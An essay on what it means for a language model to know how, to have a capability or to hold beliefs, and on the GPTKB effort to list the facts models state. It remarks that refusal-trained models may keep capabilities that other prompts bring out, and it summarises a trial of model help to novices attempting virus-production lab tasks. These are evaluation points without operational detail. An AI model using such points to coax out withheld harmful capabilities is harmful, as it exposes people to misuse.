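Wang (2015), in *A Logic of Knowing How*, handles cases where someone knows how to do something but lacks what they need to do it, such as working arms or sugar, by including the required circumstances in the statement of what they know. The formula Kh(*ψ*, *φ*) means that an agent knows how to bring about *φ* given *ψ*. For example, a pianist with a broken arm knows how to play given two working arms. The formula is true when there is a sequence of actions that the agent can always complete from any state where *ψ* holds, and that always ends in a state where *φ* holds.

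Wang's main example is a floor plan. In a small version, rooms A, B, C and D stand in a row from left to right, and stairs lead up from A, B and C to the rooms directly above them. During a fire, the only safe rooms are C and the ones above B and C. Someone in the smoke knows only that they are in A or B. Do they know how to reach safety?

| Plan | Starting from A | Starting from B | Guaranteed to work? |
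|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | Room above A: not safe | Room above B: safe | No |
| Go right twice | Room C: safe | Room D: not safe | No |
| Go right, then up | Room above B: safe | Room above C: safe | Yes |

If *ψ* is "in A or B" and *φ* is "in a safe room", then Kh(*ψ*, *φ*) is true, because going right and then up works from both rooms.

The same plan has to work from every starting point. Wang gives the example of a doctor whose patient has a symptom with two possible causes. Each cause has a treatment that works, but no single treatment works for both, so a doctor who knows only the symptom doesn't know how to cure the patient. Under this definition, people who win the lottery don't know how to win it either, since buying a ticket doesn't guarantee winning.

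Know-how of this kind can be combined. Someone who knows how to get from *ψ* to *χ*, and from *χ* to *φ*, knows how to get from *ψ* to *φ* by carrying out the two plans in order. A list of know-how could therefore leave out many long procedures and let the reader assemble them from shorter ones. But knowing how to achieve each of two results doesn't always mean knowing how to achieve both at once. Someone may know how to open a door and how to shut it without knowing how to make it open and shut at the same time.

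Wang's definition allows only fixed sequences of actions, which is too strict for many real agents. A coding agent runs a test, reads the result and then chooses its next command, much as the doctor might order a blood test before choosing a treatment.

The definition also requires guaranteed success, which models rarely achieve. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each step of a 20-step task will finish the task only about 36% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it can't correct them. So if know-how requires only a high chance of success, someone listing what an agent knows how to do can no longer assume that it knows how to do a whole task because it knows how to do each step.

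*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a model's capabilities in this probabilistic way. A task is within a model's reach if the model's chance of solving it, within a limit on computation, meets a threshold that separates reliable success from lucky guesses. With a threshold of 90%, each step in the example would be within the agent's reach, but the whole task would not.

### Stating, doing and enabling

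Someone who asks whether a model knows how to restore a company's database from a backup could have three different things in mind.

1. **Stating.** The model can write out a correct procedure. An expert can check this by reading it.
2. **Doing.** The model can restore the database itself if someone connects it to the company's server. The test is whether the data comes back.
3. **Enabling.** A new employee who has never restored a database can do it with the model's help. Testing this requires a new employee.

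None of these guarantees the others. Ball players shift their gaze ahead of the ball to catch it, but they believe they watch it the whole way, so they can do something they would describe wrongly. A ski instructor may be able to explain a stunt that only the best athletes can perform. Correct instructions help only people who can understand and follow them.

If a model writes excellent instructions for swimming, an intellectualist can say that it knows how *one* could swim. But Stanley and Williamson's analysis is about knowing how one could do something *oneself*, and a program without a body has no way to swim. Pavese's account explains why restoring a database is different. A coding agent can carry out each instruction, such as stopping a program or copying a file, with a command. An agent disconnected from the server is in much the same position as the pianist without arms.

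On the ability view, the swimming instructions show only that the model knows how to write swimming instructions. An agent that reliably restores databases knows how to restore them, even if it explains its work poorly. Explaining how to do a task and doing it are easier to confuse when both produce text, but they still differ, since a model might give good advice about writing sonnets and write bad ones.

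Edward Craig suggests that knowing how to do something is being able to teach others to do it. On this view, a model without a body could know how to swim if people learned to swim from it. The view accounts for a coach's knowledge better than for that of a champion who can't explain what they do.

### A test for whether a model has a capability

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old idea that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. They don't want to assume that models have intentions, so they need a substitute for trying. They propose that a model can do a task if there are background conditions under which its output reliably succeeds whenever that output is best explained as directed at the task. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of picking tokens.

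A tester can change the input to find out whether an output is directed at a task. Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change to 58 when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the tester replaces "+" with "plus". If the prompt had instead begun with an instruction to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer would stay at 57 when the numbers changed, so the correct answer to 23 + 34 would be no evidence that the model can add.

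The tester asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that weren't attempts at the task, and counts how often the rest are right. If the model is reliable under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

This procedure also helps with models that have memorised a test. Harding and Sharadin cite evidence that GPT-4 had memorised much of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. A high score on those questions wouldn't show that it could reason about causes, but a tester could find out whether it can by asking new ones.

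Now consider an imaginary model that can multiply seven-digit numbers only with help.

| Conditions | Right answers | Is the model attempting multiplication? | Evidence of the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks for the answer immediately | Few | Yes | No |
| The prompt asks for the working first | Nearly all | Yes | Yes |
| The prompt includes the answer | All | No: it repeats the supplied answer even when the tester changes the numbers | No |
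| The model can use a calculator | All | Yes | Depends on whether the calculator is part of the background |

The first two rows show why a single failure proves little. The model can multiply, but it fails when given the wrong prompt. The third row shows why an attempt is required. Without that requirement, any model would have any capability for which somebody could write the answer into the prompt.

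The calculator is a harder case. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its weights and architecture and treat everything attached to it as background, though they say that this choice is largely conventional and that very complex attachments may amount to a new model. But if any tool can be part of the background, models get credit for capabilities too easily. Someone could connect a weak model to a chess program and have it relay each position and report the program's move. The model's moves would change with the position and not with the wording of the request, so it would pass the test for attempting to play chess, and it would win nearly every game. It seems quite right to say that this model can play chess like a grandmaster with that chess program, but wrong to leave out the program. The simplest solution is to name the tools when stating the capability.

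Harding and Sharadin's account also distinguishes being unable to do something from not trying to do it. Training a model to refuse requests for fraudulent emails mostly changes how often it tries to write them, and has little effect on their quality when it does. The model keeps the capability, and a different prompt may bring it out. The account has trouble with a perfectly trained model that would never try to write such an email under any conditions. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that one could add a requirement that the model have some chance of doing something that would produce the email.

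A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions in which it succeeds, but showing that it lacks the capability would mean ruling out every prompt and setting. A tester who reports that a model can't do something should therefore say how hard they tried to get it to succeed.

### Gaps between stating and doing

In experiments by Pal and colleagues (2025) and Yamin and colleagues (2026), models' bets and diagnoses did not always match the probabilities they stated, but those results concern judgments rather than procedures.

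*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) comes closer to studying procedures. It looks for signs of each model's capability in transcripts from benchmarks whose scores no longer separate the best models. In some domains, these signs appeared in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages, so a tester who read only the messages would have missed them. The paper doesn't directly compare stating with doing, because no model had to describe a procedure and then carry it out.

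The best evidence on enabling comes from biology. On benchmarks that test knowledge of laboratory procedures and how to fix them when they go wrong, leading models have outperformed experts. But laboratory work also takes hands-on skill, such as keeping cells free of contamination. (Biologists often call such skill "tacit knowledge", which is not Davies's sense of the term.)

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help beginners carry out laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the 76 in the other could use the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble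 the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out which materials to use.

The main measure was how many participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The models made no statistically significant difference to this measure or to any single task, though the difference was close to significant for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, that gap was larger and statistically significant. People with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across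 four of the tasks.

So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. From all five tasks combined, they estimated that models multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that models make success less likely.

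Both groups had plenty of text to read, so the trial measures what a model adds to a search engine and a video site. It doesn't show that text can't convey laboratory know-how. More than half of the people without models managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on hands-on skill. They could watch videos and try as often as they liked. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that seeing a technique helps more than reading about it.

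The models' clearest failure was in know-that. To assemble the DNA, participants needed to know which fragments and chemicals to use, and the models frequently gave them the wrong ones. People with models asked for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Beginners also have trouble spotting such mistakes, which may partly explain why models that do well on questions written by experts were less useful to non-experts.

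These were models from mid-2025, and models have advanced a great deal since. Better answers about DNA would remove one of the obstacles that participants faced, but wouldn't necessarily help someone whose cells keep dying for a reason they can't see or describe. It is therefore unclear how much today's models would help a beginner, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that current systems could do.

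### Facts about ways, or abilities

If intellectualism is true, know-how can go on the same list as other knowledge. One entry might be "Copying the backup to the server and then restarting the database is a way to restore it." But the entry doesn't distinguish a model that has only read the manual from one that can do the job. Whoever compiles the list would have to mark which entries the model knows in the practical way, which on Pavese's account means finding out what the model can do.

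The compiler might also have to check for luck. In Yuri Cath's example, Charlie learns to change a light bulb from correct instructions in a book that is otherwise full of deliberate errors. His belief about how to do it is true only by luck, so on most accounts it isn't knowledge. Cath thinks Charlie still knows how to change a light bulb. If he is right, know-how isn't simply a kind of know-that, and a list of know-how can include entries that a list of known facts would have to leave out.

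On the ability view, an entry describes a task and the conditions under which the model succeeds at it. Here are some entries for an imaginary model.

| Task | Tools | Limit on effort | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two seven-digit numbers | None | Immediate answer | 4% |
| Multiply two seven-digit numbers | None | 2,000 tokens of working | 97% |
| Multiply two seven-digit numbers | Calculator | One use of the calculator | 99.9% |
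| Restore a database from a backup | Access to the server | One hour | 90% |
| Help a new employee restore a database | Conversation only | One day | 60% |

The column for effort is needed because, as with Louis and π, a model may be able to work out by long reasoning what it can't answer at once. The last entry also depends on the employee, so it should record what sort of person took part in the test. Long tasks need their own entries, because high success rates on the parts don't guarantee a high rate on the whole.

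Such entries are easier to check than entries about belief, since a tester can often see whether the database has been restored. But they describe the model together with its tools. If someone connects the model to a better tool, the old entries remain true but the list becomes incomplete, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

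## How many things does a model believe?

A list of what a model believes may be endless even if the model never changes, whereas a list of what it can do gets longer whenever someone connects it to a better tool. In the standard example, someone who believes there are eight planets also seems to believe there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number.

A brain is finite, so it can't hold a separate representation for each of these beliefs. If people represent the world with something like maps, a single map of the solar system may cover them all. But most representationalists deal with the problem by distinguishing explicit from implicit belief.

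### Explicit and implicit beliefs

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person explicitly believes something if their mind contains a representation with that content that plays the role of a belief. They implicitly believe it if they believe it without such a representation. Most people who learned about the solar system at school probably believe explicitly that there are eight planets, and only implicitly that there are fewer than 11. An explicit belief can be a standing belief, because the representation stays in memory when it is not in use.

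Theories differ on what a person implicitly believes. In some formal models of belief, people believe everything that follows logically from their explicit beliefs, so anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would already believe every theorem that follows from them, including those nobody has proved. Daniel Dennett suggested, more narrowly, that people implicitly believe what they could swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. Someone who explicitly believes there are eight planets would then implicitly believe there are fewer than 11, because the derivation takes almost no time.

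Hartry Field and William Lycan pointed out that swiftness is a matter of degree. With a little arithmetic, each of these follows from there being eight planets:

- The number of planets is even.
- The number of planets is the cube of 2.
- The number of planets is the sixth Fibonacci number (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8).
- The fifth power of the number of planets is 32,768.

Most adults would see the first at once and need a few seconds to a few minutes for the others. Although there may be a sharp line between explicit and implicit beliefs, since a mind either contains the representation or doesn't, there is none between what a person implicitly believes and what they could work out but don't yet believe.

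Many useful words are vague in this way, and nobody needs to know exactly how many hairs a bald man can have. But counting beliefs requires a cut-off, because the total depends on it. A cut-off in seconds would also have odd results, since people would lose some of their beliefs when they were tired and regain them when they were alert again.

### Ten thousand mountains

Suppose a model has stored the heights of 10,000 mountains, all different. These heights determine which of any two mountains is higher. Each mountain can be compared with 9,999 others, and halving the total to avoid counting each pair twice gives 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 comparisons. An auditor reading one per second without a break would need about 19 months.

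An auditor checking the model's accuracy should ask for the heights and compare them with a survey. Including the comparisons between mountains would add a lot of reading and could make the error rate misleading. If 100 of the heights are wrong, the error rate for heights is 1%. Those 100 mountains appear in 994,950 comparisons, about 2% of the total, but many of these comparisons will still be right, since Everest would still come out highest if the model got its height wrong by ten metres. A claim that a model is right about 99% of what it believes therefore means little unless we know which list the figure refers to.

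A trekking company whose customers ask which of two peaks is higher needs to know whether the model compares heights correctly, because a model may know both heights and still get the comparison wrong. The model may also have learned from a guidebook that one peak is higher than another without knowing either height, in which case the comparison is itself an explicit belief.

The reversal failures raise a further difficulty. A person who believes that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can quickly infer that Tom Cruise is Pfeiffer's son. Models could make this inference when the fact was in the prompt, but often couldn't name the son when a question mentioned only Pfeiffer. A model might still find the answer by going through actors one at a time and recalling each one's mother. So the same conclusion can take one quick step from what a model has stored or a long search, depending on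 which person the question names.

### The queen that comes out early

Dennett argued against Fodor using the example of a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early". This habit emerges from the way many specific strategies work together. The belief isn't explicit, because nothing in the program has that content, and it isn't implicit by Dennett's test, because nobody could swiftly derive it from anything the program represents.

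A representationalist might dismiss the example, since most philosophers would say that such a program has no literal beliefs. But a person could be like the program. A manager might never have had the thought that people with gaps in their employment history are unreliable. She likes recent references, prefers candidates who use the latest software and is impressed by steady promotion, so she turns down nearly everyone who has taken a few years off. Some people would say that she believes such applicants are unreliable, whether she knows it or not.

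A representationalist who denies this leaves out something many people would call a belief. But one who accepts it, and says there is a belief wherever behaviour has the right pattern, has made representations irrelevant and turned the theory into dispositionalism or interpretationism.

A middle position would count a tendency as a belief only if it has a single cause inside the system, as Davies requires for tacit knowledge. This would exclude the chess program and probably the manager. The requirement is reasonable for a theory of belief but poor for an audit, because an employer whose screening model rejects job applicants with gaps in their employment needs to know about it whether the rejections have one cause or twenty.

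There is also no natural way to count such tendencies. The program gets its queen out early, and it may also do so before castling, within ten moves, or sooner than most grandmasters would. We could count these as four beliefs or as one belief described four ways.

### One belief or two

The number of beliefs also depends on what a proposition is. On the coarse-grained view, propositions are sets of possible worlds, so all mathematical truths are the same proposition because they are true in every world. On a fine-grained view, two propositions can be true in the same worlds and still differ, for instance because they have different parts, as sentences do. "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" then express different propositions, and every other sum anyone could write down expresses another.

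"Everest is higher than K2" and "K2 is lower than Everest" are true in the same worlds, so they are one entry on the coarse-grained view. On a fine-grained view they might be two, which would double the list of mountain comparisons to 99,990,000.

Robert Stalnaker, who defends the coarse-grained view, tried to avoid its consequences for mathematics by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences. In some possible worlds, people use "cosine" for something else, and the sentence "the cosine of 0 is 1" is false. So believing that this sentence is true differs from believing that "1 + 1 = 2" is true. Few philosophers have accepted this proposal. It also doesn't help anyone compiling a list, because a belief about an English sentence differs from a belief about its French translation, and one reason for listing propositions was to avoid a separate entry for every language.

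Names cause a similar problem. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong but would deny that Clark Kent is, because she doesn't know that they are the same man. On one well-known view, a name contributes only the individual it refers to, so "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" express the same proposition. Lois would then believe that Clark Kent is strong, even though she would deny it.

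Suppose a hospital's model gives the right diagnosis when someone asks about patient 4417, but not when they ask about Ms Okafor, who is patient 4417. Philosophers can disagree about whether the model has one belief about her that it fails to express when asked about her by name, or has a belief about the number and none about the name. The hospital should test both ways of asking regardless, because a curious neighbour is likely to know Ms Okafor's name but not her number.

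### Beliefs and their neighbours

Counting beliefs is harder still if holists are right that the content of each depends on many of the others. One argument for holism, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, again uses Ani and Sanjay, who both believe that salmon are fish. Suppose that Ani's other beliefs gradually become stranger, until she thinks that a fish is any animal on Earth that Martians often visit, and that they visit only salmon, leopards and a couple of other species. She still says that salmon are fish, but she plainly doesn't believe what Sanjay believes. No single step seems to be where they stopped sharing a belief, so the holist concludes that every step made a small difference to the content of Ani's belief.

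The argument is not decisive. An atomist can reply that the boundary between sharing a belief and not sharing it is vague, and that small changes far from the boundary make no difference. Holists also have to explain why Shakespeare and a modern doctor seem to share the belief that blood is red. Shakespeare died before William Harvey published his account of how blood circulates, and his other beliefs about blood were very different from the doctor's. A holist could say which differences in the surrounding beliefs matter a lot and which hardly matter, but no one has made an influential attempt.

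Suppose a developer trains a model further and compares lists of its beliefs from before and after. If atomism is true, the developer can count the entries that have appeared or disappeared. If holism is true, many entries that look the same have changed slightly, and the number of changes depends on how small a difference the developer counts.

Fodor's picture of stored sentences suits atomism, because one sentence can be in the belief box whatever else is there. Dispositionalists and interpretationists tend towards holism, because they identify beliefs with overlapping patterns of behaviour. When researchers edited single facts in a model, most of its other answers stayed the same, and an atomist could cite this as evidence. But if an edited model says that the Eiffel Tower is in another city and still names it as a sight in Paris, a holist can question whether the model means what other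 speakers mean when they say where the tower is.

### When a model reasons for hours

Dennett's test depends on what a believer could derive swiftly, and it's not obvious how to apply it to a machine. Tokens are a better unit than seconds because they measure how much the model writes before it answers. If we used seconds, a faster chip would give the same model more beliefs. A natural cutoff is what the model can answer without writing any reasoning first. But this would exclude a great deal that a model gets right after a few lines of working, and many people now use models that reason at length before replying.

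Here is how the choice might affect four propositions for an imaginary model that explicitly believes there are eight planets and that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother.

| Proposition | Reaches it at once | Reaches it after a page of reasoning | Reaches it after hours of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are fewer than 20 planets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4,817 × 3,296 = 15,876,832 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise | No | No | Yes, by going through actors |
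| A certain new algorithm works | No | No | Yes |

The last row has a real counterpart. Suppose a company wants to connect some towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is called a minimum spanning tree. Most undergraduate algorithms courses teach ways to find one, and according to *Topics in Graph Algorithms* (Chekuri, 2024), two simple rules are enough to prove the standard methods correct. If all the prices differ, the tree includes the cheapest link between any group of towns and the rest, and excludes the most expensive link in any loop.

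For decades, computer scientists wanted to know whether a computer could always find the tree in linear time, meaning that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had a linear-time method that relied on random choices, but the best method without them was very slightly slower. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song presented a linear-time method that needs no random choices in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely the model 6.2 Astra on two of its high-effort settings. The three researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

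Nobody had published such an algorithm, so the model presumably hadn't stored it during training. If a model implicitly believes whatever it can derive with any amount of effort, this one believed that the algorithm worked before it started writing. That seems wrong, because a mathematician who spends a year proving a theorem doesn't discover at the end that she had believed it all along. Even more strangely, the coarse-grained view implies that everyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 already believed that the algorithm was correct.

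It is more natural to say that the model came to believe this while reasoning. The weights stayed the same, so the new belief belongs to that conversation. In a new conversation the model would have to work out the algorithm again, and might fail. The model may well have had some credence beforehand that a linear-time method existed, as many computer scientists presumably did, but that is different from believing that a particular method works.

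For an audit, allowing for such results matters more than deciding whether to call them beliefs. An auditor who gives a model one page to answer can report only what it concludes within that page, and the model may reach other conclusions if it runs all night.

### Listing a basis and deriving the rest

If the full list is endless, as Chalmers concedes in his proposal for logging a system's thoughts, the obvious remedy is to list a finite basis and treat everything else as derived, like the theorems of geometry. This seems to work for the mountains, where the basis would contain 10,000 heights and a rule for comparing them.

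One difficulty is deciding what goes into the basis. Representationalists sometimes say that people have core beliefs and derive others from them, such as the belief that there are fewer than 2,342,609 beers in the fridge. Schwitzgebel, whose argument Stephen Downes summarises, objects that the distinction between core and derived beliefs has no practical importance or empirical support and doesn't match how people ordinarily attribute beliefs. Logic doesn't determine which beliefs are core either, because one height and the 9,999 differences between neighbouring mountains would imply the same comparisons as the 10,000 heights.

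For a model, the distinction could in principle have empirical support, because researchers can change one stored item and see which answers change with it. But the items they found might not form a consistent set of axioms. A model may store the heights of K2 and Everest and also have learned, from an inaccurate website, that K2 is the highest mountain in the world. In standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a basis with all these entries would imply that Everest is in Africa, though the model is unlikely to give that answer. To predict the model's answers, a reader also needs to know which conclusions it draws, and the basis doesn't include that information.

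The minimum spanning tree algorithm shows how much a basis can leave out even when every entry is true. If, in October 2026, someone had printed everything the model had stored about graphs, including the two rules and all the published methods, researchers couldn't have learned from the printout that the model was about to find a linear-time method without random choices. They already had most of that information and had failed to find such a method themselves. Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on the problem.

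No general method could fill this gap. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every set of premises and every possible conclusion, whether the conclusion follows. If the model's effort is limited, an auditor can determine whether it reaches the conclusion within that limit, but may have to run the model all the way to the limit to find out.

### Harmless entries, harmful combinations

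A basis is most misleading when the danger lies in a combination. Suppose that a hospital removes every diagnosis from a model's training data, and that a list of what the model has stored includes these three entries:

1. Ms Okafor was in room 12 on 3 March.
2. A nurse gave the patient in room 12 metformin on 3 March.
3. Doctors mostly prescribe metformin for type 2 diabetes.

The first might come from a visitors' log, the second from a pharmacy record without names, and the third from any textbook. An auditor who reads the entries one by one could reasonably pass all three, but together they make it likely that Ms Okafor has diabetes. Deleting the diagnosis has turned an explicit belief into one the model can still derive. Similarly, every step in the production of a nerve agent might appear in some ordinary chemistry book, even though no such book gives the order of the steps.

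An auditor can't feasibly check every combination of entries. A basis of 10,000 entries has 49,995,000 pairs, over 166 billion sets of three, and about 2.7 × 10<sup>33</sup> sets of ten. Most of these combinations don't matter, but the auditor can't tell which ones do by looking at the entries separately.

The auditor can also ask the model directly for the harmful conclusion, Ms Okafor's diagnosis. This avoids the search through combinations, but it only works for harms that someone has thought of, and it makes little use of the list. The result also depends on how long the model thinks. A model that immediately answers "I don't know" may find the link between room 12 and the metformin if it has an hour.

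## What happened when researchers tried to write down everything a model believes?

Since 2024, a group of researchers, most of them at TU Dresden, have been trying to list the facts that language models hold. Their project is called GPTKB, where KB stands for knowledge base, a database of facts. Ordinary tests cover only what somebody thought to ask about, so GPTKB uses each of a model's answers to generate the next questions.

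### How the crawl works

GPTKB records each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Vannevar Bush, birth place, Everett). Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built the first version from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and describe it in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*.

1. **Start with one entity.** They chose Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who in 1945 imagined a system of linked documents.
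2. **Ask for facts.** The prompt asks for every fact the model knows about the entity, as triples. It suggests 50 to 100 or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and asks for an empty list if the model doesn't know the subject.
3. **Pick out new entities.** The same model sorts the objects into named entities, such as MIT, and everything else, such as dates.
4. **Queue and repeat.** Each new entity joins a queue, and the program asks about it in turn. MIT is one step from Bush, Alan Turing two and Kyoto three.
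5. **Merge duplicates.** The program merges relations with similar names, such as "isA" and "instanceOf", which reduced 788,000 relations to 567,000. It merges two people only if they have the same birth date, similar names and 30% of their triples in common.

The researchers stopped the crawl ten steps from Bush. By then they had asked the model about 5.8 million names and received facts about 2.9 million of them, 101 million triples in all. The crawl took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs.

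To check accuracy, the researchers searched the web for 1,000 of the triples and had another model judge whether the results supported each one. It rated 31% true, 61% plausible and 8% implausible or false. For 17% of the entities, the researchers found no evidence of existence. Some plainly came from repeating a pattern, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

In a later paper from the project, *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues assess the first version more harshly. They estimate that the model made up more than 60% of the triples, and report that some entities had over 100,000 triples, nearly all invented. If this estimate and the earlier one are both right, most of the triples rated plausible were invented.

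### A hundred million statements from GPT-4.1

For version 1.5, the researchers switched to GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models of mid-2025. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *GPTKB v1.5* that the crawl took 18 days, cost $14,136 and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. An automated check of 1,000 triples found 75.5% true and 19.5% false. A manual check of 100 found 75% true and 14% false, and most of the rest were too garbled to judge.

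*Mining the Mind* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyses this list and contrasts its accuracy with GPT-4.1's 90.2% on MMLU, a popular exam for language models. The comparison is loose because MMLU is multiple choice and also tests reasoning. Surprisingly, accuracy didn't fall as the crawl moved away from Bush, even though fewer and fewer of the entities appeared in Wikidata, a large public database.

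Ghosh and colleagues also examined 50 triples that they couldn't verify. The object was wrong in 32 of them. For example, one gave William McKinley, who died in 1901, as the current representative of an Ohio congressional district. Nine had a doubtful subject, such as a British Army officer who never existed. The other nine had a strange relation, probably because the program that made the list had merged relations with different meanings, so they are weak evidence about the model itself.

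The list is heavily skewed towards the English-speaking world. Of the nationalities it gives, 31.5% are American and 12.4% British, while only about 1% are Chinese.

The figures on gender are harder to interpret. The list labels 1.16 people female for every one it labels male, but when the researchers asked ChatGPT directly, it said it probably knew of more men. Ghosh and colleagues count that answer as false. However, the list gives a gender for only about 22% of people. In the first version of the list, the label "female" outnumbered "male" by 15,000 to 8,000, even though more of the people had male first names than female ones. The model may mention gender more often when describing women, in which case ChatGPT's answer could be right.

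### The marriage test

If Ann is married to Bob, then Bob is married to Ann. But of the 402,333 triples in version 1.5 that name someone's spouse, only 65,339 (16%) have a matching triple with the names reversed. In the first version, about 8,000 of 318,000 did (2.5%).

This looks like the reversal curse on a large scale, but it could have other causes. The model may never have been queried about the spouse during the crawl, or the spouse may be listed under another name. The marriage may also be fictitious. The first version, for example, gave the cartoonist Jorge Cham a wife the model had made up, and there is no reason to expect a model queried about an invented person to name the right husband.

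Ghosh and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 for the missing half of 100 of these pairs. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest. More than half of the names it got right were already in the list, under another version of the subject's name. So most of the gaps come from the model's answers and not from an incomplete crawl, though it is unclear how many of the original marriages were real.

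### Newer lists

Both of these versions identify an entity by its name, which causes two kinds of error. New York City appears under at least seven names, including "N.Y.C.", and one entry can mix facts about Munich the city with facts about the film *Munich*. GPTKB 2.0, which Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, gives each entity a number and a short description. When a name comes up, a model compares it with similar entries to determine whether it refers to one of them or to something new. GPTKB 2.0 keeps 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law" apart and has merged 128 names for the United States into one entry.

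| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Time | Cost | Rated true by automated check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 92.8% |

The last column overstates how much the models' knowledge improved. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the 92.8% falls to 80% when the judge doesn't see the description of the subject. The earlier versions had no descriptions, so 80% may be a fairer comparison with 75.5%. Much of the gain seems to come from making clear which subject a triple is about, such as which Munich.

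In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) present the newest addition, a tool that lets anyone run a smaller crawl on a chosen topic. Their largest example, which started from Berlin and covered Germany, ran out of new entities after 6.3 days, with 223,237 triples. They also cite a proposal that developers should publish such lists alongside their models to help with auditing.

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) collected encyclopedia articles instead of triples. It had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million articles from memory, following the links in each one to find new subjects. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims checked on subjects it covers and contradicted only 1.2%. It didn't settle the other 30.5%, which could be obscure facts or plausible inventions.

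### What the crawl leaves out

A crawl that stops after ten steps doesn't query the model about the entities it finds on the last one. To test how much this matters, Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls on three topics: ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the German stock index DAX 40. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, every crawl eventually ran out of new entities, and the ones on Babylon took about 20 steps to do so. The first version of GPTKB and version 1.5 both stopped at ten, so they probably cut off many topics of that size. GPTKB 2.0 also seems unfinished, since its published averages imply that only about a million of its 1.6 million entities have any triples of their own.

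Some crawls showed no sign of ending, and running them for longer would add entries that contain no new knowledge. After four days, Llama 4 Scout had produced 440,000 supposed entities for Babylon, including Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. A smaller model called Teuken kept adding the syllable "mu" to the name of a Babylonian king and listing each result as a new person. The Italian crawl with GPT-4.1-mini kept producing longer names for the government of Elam.

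The wording of the prompt also shapes the list. The prompt for the first version contains the numbers 10 and 50. In that version, 860,000 entities have exactly 10 triples, 66,000 have exactly 50, and most of the others have close to one of those numbers. The length also varies when the same question is repeated. When the researchers asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 answers contained about 21 triples and 32 contained about 38. The length of an entry is therefore a poor guide to how much the model knows about its subject.

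*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) tested several prompts by comparing the model's statements with reference texts on 10,000 subjects. Requiring the model to use a standard set of relations made its statements considerably more accurate, but they covered less of what the texts contained. Telling the model to be more cautious or more generous had little effect.

The prompt language can matter even more. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco when prompted in Spanish and 51,200 when prompted in English. Version 1.5 used English prompts, and 91.5% of its content is in English.

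The starting point matters much less. Crawls on Babylon from ten different starting points, such as King Hammurabi and the Hanging Gardens, differed no more than repeated crawls from the same one. But a crawl can reach only what the model names in its answers. A crawl starting from Vannevar Bush would find Ms Okafor, the hospital patient, only if the model mentioned her when listing facts about something else. Ghosh and colleagues found almost no sensitive personal information in version 1.5, but they warn that this doesn't guarantee privacy, because they did not try to extract any.

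### Estimating what is missing

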